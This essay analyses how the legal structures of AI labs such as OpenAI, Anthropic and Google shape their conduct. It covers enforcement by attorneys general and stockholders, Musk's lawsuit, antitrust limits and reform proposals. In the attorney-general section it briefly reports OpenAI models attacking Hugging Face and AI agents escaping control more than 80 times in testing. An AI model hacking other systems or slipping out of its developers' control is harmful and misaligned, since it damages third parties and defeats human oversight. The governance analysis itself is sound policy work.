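Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' practices. Because OpenAI has changed its structure twice, she can also compare its practices under different structures. She finds that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whereas they should behave differently from one another if structure mattered much.

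She attributes this to each lab's need to keep raising money, and so to satisfy whoever supplies it. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement from two weeks earlier, Lévesque (2026) argued that approaching stock-market listings increase this pressure and that going public will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

She claims that corporate structure "alone does not force" AI companies to live up to their missions. OpenAI's history supports this well, since the nonprofit had full formal control when Microsoft got its veto over mergers and when executives turned down the superalignment team. She also claims that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest. This second claim is much stronger, because a single clear exception is enough to refute it.

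Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon looks like that exception. Lévesque could reply that the refusal protected Anthropic's reputation and helped it recruit. But if any later benefit makes a costly decision good business, no decision could count against her claim.

Her comparison also can't isolate the effect of structure. All three companies train similar models, hire from the same small group of researchers and fear the same competitors. Their leaders also all believe they have to be at the frontier to influence how AI turns out. Either the shared pressure or the shared belief could make the companies alike, and a sample of three is too small to separate the two explanations.

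Legal scholars have reached conclusions close to her milder claim. Weiss (2026) argues that the importance of such structures is largely overstated, because outsiders appointed to protect the public often lack the tools or influence to restrain insiders who seek profit. Weiss adds that a profit cap does little to restrain an investor with strategic reasons for investing. Microsoft is such an investor, since Amy Hood expected its cloud sales to OpenAI to earn far more than the capped investment. In a 2025 chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review uses "amoral drift" to mean a company's gradual slide from its social purpose.

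Safety ratings don't settle whether mission structures change what labs do either. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Euronews (2025) reported that analysts found none of the eight companies in the institute's index had a testable plan for keeping highly capable AI under human control. The small lead of the two mission-led labs is hard to interpret because the Future of Life Institute (2026) uses a company's structure and mandate as one of its indicators. A lab that gets credit for its mission structure will score somewhat higher even if the structure has no effect on the lab's behavior.

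### The structure or its leaders?

Suppose a lab that puts its mission first would refuse the Pentagon in eight out of ten such disputes, and a lab that cares only about its reputation and staff would refuse in four. Someone who initially thought Anthropic was equally likely to be either kind of lab should conclude, after the refusal, that there is a two-thirds chance it puts its mission first. The refusal is useful evidence about Anthropic's leaders but almost no evidence about the trust, because leaders who care about the mission would have refused with or without it.

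Founders who design an elaborate structure to protect a mission probably care about it more than most founders do, so they would also be more likely to show restraint in an ordinary corporation. A researcher could separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the founders' commitment by assigning legal structures to labs at random, but no founder or investor would accept that.

Secrecy at labs hides both the failures and the successes of mission structures. The public learned about the India test only because former insiders talked, and about Kolter's two delays only because Musk sued. There may have been other delays, contracts that labs quietly turned down, and warnings that executives ignored. Labs have good reason to publicise their restraint, so the known cases probably make them look more responsible than they are.

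A structure can also influence a lab without anyone using its formal powers. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon knowing that investors had little chance of removing him, because they elected only one of Anthropic's directors. Executives at OpenAI may drop a risky plan because they expect Kolter's committee to object, just as OpenAI may have avoided proposing deals that Microsoft would veto. But Amodei's protection came from limiting investors' votes, and founders such as Mark Zuckerberg have that protection at companies with no public mission.

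The clearest evidence that a mission structure changed what a lab did would be a case in which executives wanted to go ahead, a body responsible for the mission stopped them, and its decision lasted. Altman's dismissal in 2023 did not last. No known case at Anthropic meets even the first two conditions. Kolter's two delays might meet all three, and outsiders could check if OpenAI published what its executives had proposed, what the committee asked them to change, and how long each model was delayed.

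## Who can enforce a lab's mission from outside?

Under American law, several outside groups may be able to sue a lab's directors and trustees for neglecting its mission. The easiest cases to bring, though, have little to do with the mission.

| Who acts | What they must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, under charity law | A charity's directors misused its assets or broke their duties | Court orders, return of assets, removal of directors |
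| Stockholders of a PBC | Directors decided without informing themselves, had a personal interest, or made a choice no sensible person would | Mainly court orders; any damages usually go to the company |
| Donors | Their gifts carried binding conditions, which the charity broke | Court orders, return of money to the charity |
| Competition authorities | A deal gives an investor influence or control and harms competition | A ban on the deal, or conditions |
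| Attorneys general and private groups, under consumer law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and repayment; penalties for public officials only |

### What can an attorney general do?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has "primary responsibility" under state law for supervising charitable trusts, according to his agreement with OpenAI. The law also covers charities from other states that do business in California, so he can supervise the OpenAI Foundation even though it is a Delaware nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a similar power under common law. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in this way.

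Bonta may have to apply Delaware's rules. Courts normally judge directors by the law of the state where their organisation is incorporated, a principle known as the internal affairs doctrine. Critics who petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the doctrine didn't apply here. OpenAI (2025) cast doubt on this in its reply, referring to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability". The October 2025 agreement describes the Foundation directors' duties as those set by Delaware law, which suggests that OpenAI's position prevailed.

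An attorney general can't win a charity case just by showing that directors made a poor decision. A self-dealing case is easier to win because a judge doesn't have to decide what the mission requires. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year after the restructuring, points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with Bonta. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Such a contract can be legal if directors who have no stake in it know the facts and approve it, but an attorney general could demand proof that they did.

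Bonta's agreement should help him get such proof. OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI has to give his office "timely information" about its operations. If the Foundation proposes to give up some of its main rights, he can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense.

The arrangement doesn't seem to have worked well after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public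 information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which is close to saying it neglected its mission. But Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not charity law. He therefore has to prove that OpenAI misled or endangered the public, not that any director was disloyal to the Foundation. There is no public sign that he or Jennings has gone to court over OpenAI's governance since the restructuring.

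Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how a court counts violations. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million users who had read misleading statements about safety. The Foundation would pay its half from money meant for charity.

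Critics want Bonta to use his charity powers as well. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian civic groups, asked him to revisit the 2025 deal, have an independent expert value the nonprofit's assets, and review whether its board was independent enough. The coalition argued that OpenAI may have withheld important facts from him. This could matter legally because he agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material. But investors have since put more than $100 billion into the new structure, and a judge would hesitate to undo it. Bonta would probably get more by threatening to reopen the deal and bargaining for changes, as he did in 2025.

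He also has reasons not to press OpenAI too hard. According to the agreement, the company contributes thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year to California's economy. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), which announced the deal, lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he won. A state that fears losing a large employer is less able to discipline it, much as a lab is less able to discipline a supplier it can't replace.

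### Stockholders can sue, but the public can't

Delaware law lets stockholders of Anthropic and OpenAI Group sue directors who neglect their duty to balance profit with other interests. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the 2% of shares needed to meet the threshold would cost $25 billion. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and the Foundation each own that much, but smaller holders would have to combine their shares. The threshold would fall to $2 million on the day OpenAI listed. Anthropic is already listed, so anyone with about 17,000 shares could meet its threshold at early December's price.

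Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue. Suppose a board reads the test results for a risky model, discusses who might be harmed, and approves the launch. If the model later causes serious damage, a court would probably still side with the directors, because they informed themselves and made a defensible choice. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give them a conflict of interest. Directors who never asked for the results would have a weaker defense. The duty to balance therefore mostly makes directors follow a careful procedure.

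Stockholders can also use this duty against the mission. An investor who loses money because the board delayed a model could claim that the directors gave too little weight to stockholders' interests. That investor would face the same difficulties in court, so the law protects cautious directors about as well as reckless ones.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission. Under Delaware law, its directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in its public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to humanity, so the opposite rule would let anyone sue it. But Delaware's rule leaves enforcement to stockholders, who would lose money if the directors put the mission first. A safety charity could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of Anthropic shares, though it would normally have to own them before the decision it wanted to challenge.

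A company can also stop being a PBC. Until 2020 a Delaware PBC needed two-thirds of the votes to do so, but now a board proposal and a simple majority are normally enough. Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. It dropped that status in May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI didn't announce the change, and the press reported it only in August 2025. Musk's AI work is now part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit company.

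OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to change their missions. The Foundation could refuse to let OpenAI Group do so, and at Anthropic the trust's directors could block the change if they held a majority of the board. These protections come from special rights that each company added, since the PBC form itself offers very little protection.

### Musk's lawsuit

Donors to a charity normally can't sue over how it uses their gifts. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, argued that he could because his donations had created a charitable trust, with binding conditions on how OpenAI could use the money.

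Elon Musk brought three claims to trial in 2026, GeekWire reported. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and return the defendants' gains to the nonprofit. His expert put those gains at up to $134 billion.

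If Musk's claim against Microsoft had succeeded, any dominant investor could have been held liable for helping a lab abandon its mission. Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach and substantially assisted it, as one of Microsoft's lawyers explained in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). His main exhibit was a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott doubted that OpenAI's donors had meant to fund "a closed, for profit thing". Microsoft's lawyers answered that nobody had told the company of any conditions on Musk's gifts, and that it had looked for some and found none. That defence would be harder for investors to use now, because a public agreement sets out OpenAI's obligations to its nonprofit.

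The jury never got that far, because on 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. In September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI seemed "essentially captured by Microsoft", but he first sued in February 2024. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim of a breach, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

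The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Microsoft knew of any breach. OpenAI's lawyers said their evidence on timing also undermined Musk's other arguments, because it showed that he had long known the mission would need billions of dollars. They may be right, but a finding that he sued too late doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises.

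Such a time limit is especially awkward for mission cases because labs usually drift from their missions gradually. A donor has little evidence at the first sign of drift but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. The CMA had a similar problem with Microsoft's slowly growing influence. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charity case, so he may still be able to raise some of the questions that Musk's case left open.

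By 22 May Musk had asked for permission to appeal immediately, and OpenAI had opposed the request. He needed permission because the trial covered only part of his case, and a losing party normally has to wait until the court has decided every claim. An appeal would also be difficult to win, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

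Musk was a poor representative of the public because he ran a competing lab. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join his lawsuit. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the office said Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. He had led a $97 billion bid for them two months earlier. Yet his lawsuit revealed far more about OpenAI's governance than OpenAI had ever published, so a competitor can be a useful investigator even if nobody should trust it to choose the remedy.

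### Why competition law offers little help

As the Inflection case showed, competition authorities can examine an investor's power over a lab, but not to protect the lab's mission. To block an investment, an American authority must persuade a court that the investment may substantially lessen competition. American law also generally bars a person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, which makes it risky for a cloud company to put its executives on a lab's board. These rules limit what Amazon or Google can do at Anthropic. But if Anthropic's founders abandoned the mission on their own, a competition authority would have no reason to intervene.

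Competition law can discourage caution. A lab may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but agreeing with competitors to do the same could break the law. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

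Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding among its members to protect public safety. This ruling matters for labs that would slow down only if others did too, and it could complicate the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a careful rival.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026

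On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They sued under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used four days later. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

A private plaintiff can use this law only after losing money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the nonprofits' claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may get past this first obstacle.

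Proving the rest will be harder. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful, including releasing systems that hack other people's computers and developing artificial general intelligence. Hacking is already illegal, and the nonprofits can point to recent incidents. But no law forbids building artificial general intelligence, so they would have to persuade a judge that doing so is unfair or a public nuisance. The judge would also have to decide which models count as too advanced and how to check that five companies had stopped. A complete freeze seems very unlikely.

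The case doesn't depend on any company's mission, since Google and Meta, which have no mission structure, face the same accusations as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the evidence consists of the labs' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If such statements help plaintiffs win, other executives may say less about the dangers they see.

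State governments have asked for narrower orders that a judge might be more willing to grant. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless the company can ensure that such AI shares human values.

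After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It had restarted its largest training run only on 28 August, so it isn't clear whether this was a new pause and whether Florida's request influenced it.

### Proposals for stronger enforcement

In a 2025 petition, a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and a partner group asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a nonprofit with a "genuinely independent" board. A milder reform would require most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors to have no seat on OpenAI Group's board. Only two of the eleven qualify now, so four more would have to give up their seats at the company.

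Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would find it easier to criticise the company, but they would know less about it. OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 relied heavily on one executive's account and had trouble defending their decision. Their experience is a good argument for giving an independent board its own staff, but a weaker one for having directors supervise themselves.

**Publishing investor agreements.** Outsiders still can't read Anthropic's trust agreement or the milestones in Amazon's contract with OpenAI. Listed companies in the United States must already file their most important contracts, but they may black out terms they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors. That can hide terms that matter a great deal to a lab's mission but have little effect on its share price.

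Full publication could hurt the labs. If Google could see what Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, it would know how little it needed to undercut Amazon by to win an order. A rule could avoid most of this harm by letting companies keep prices secret while making them publish approval rights, conditions for later instalments, and any right to use a model that the lab has decided not to release. Companies would still object that milestones reveal their plans, but they could publish the milestones a year late.

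**Wider rights to sue.** Legislators could let employees, users or public-interest groups sue a lab that neglects its mission. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, opposes new private rights to sue over AI. It argues that such rights encourage abusive lawsuits and that private lawsuits should be reserved for people who have suffered an injury. Musk's case supports this concern, since a competitor with a broad right to sue could use it to slow down or take over a lab.

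An attorney general could decide which outsiders may sue. California law already lets the attorney general authorise a private person to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, and legislators could create something similar for PBCs. Nonprofits with good evidence could then sue even if the state had no lawyers to spare, and the attorney general could refuse permission to the lab's competitors. But a state that didn't want to upset a large employer could refuse the nonprofits too.

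**Direct safety regulation.** A legislature could require every lab to meet the same safety standards, whatever its mission or legal form. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears this would help China, whose labs wouldn't have to follow American rules. That is a serious objection to a long freeze on development, but it is less convincing against independent audits or secure test environments, which need not delay a model by much.

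Regulation would also weaken the labs' main excuse for breaking their own promises, because a lab gives up much less by taking a precaution if its competitors have to take it too. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because its competitors hadn't made one. OpenAI says it wants rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". After the Hugging Face attack, it asked California's governor to add independent audits and shutdown controls to the state's AI safety law.
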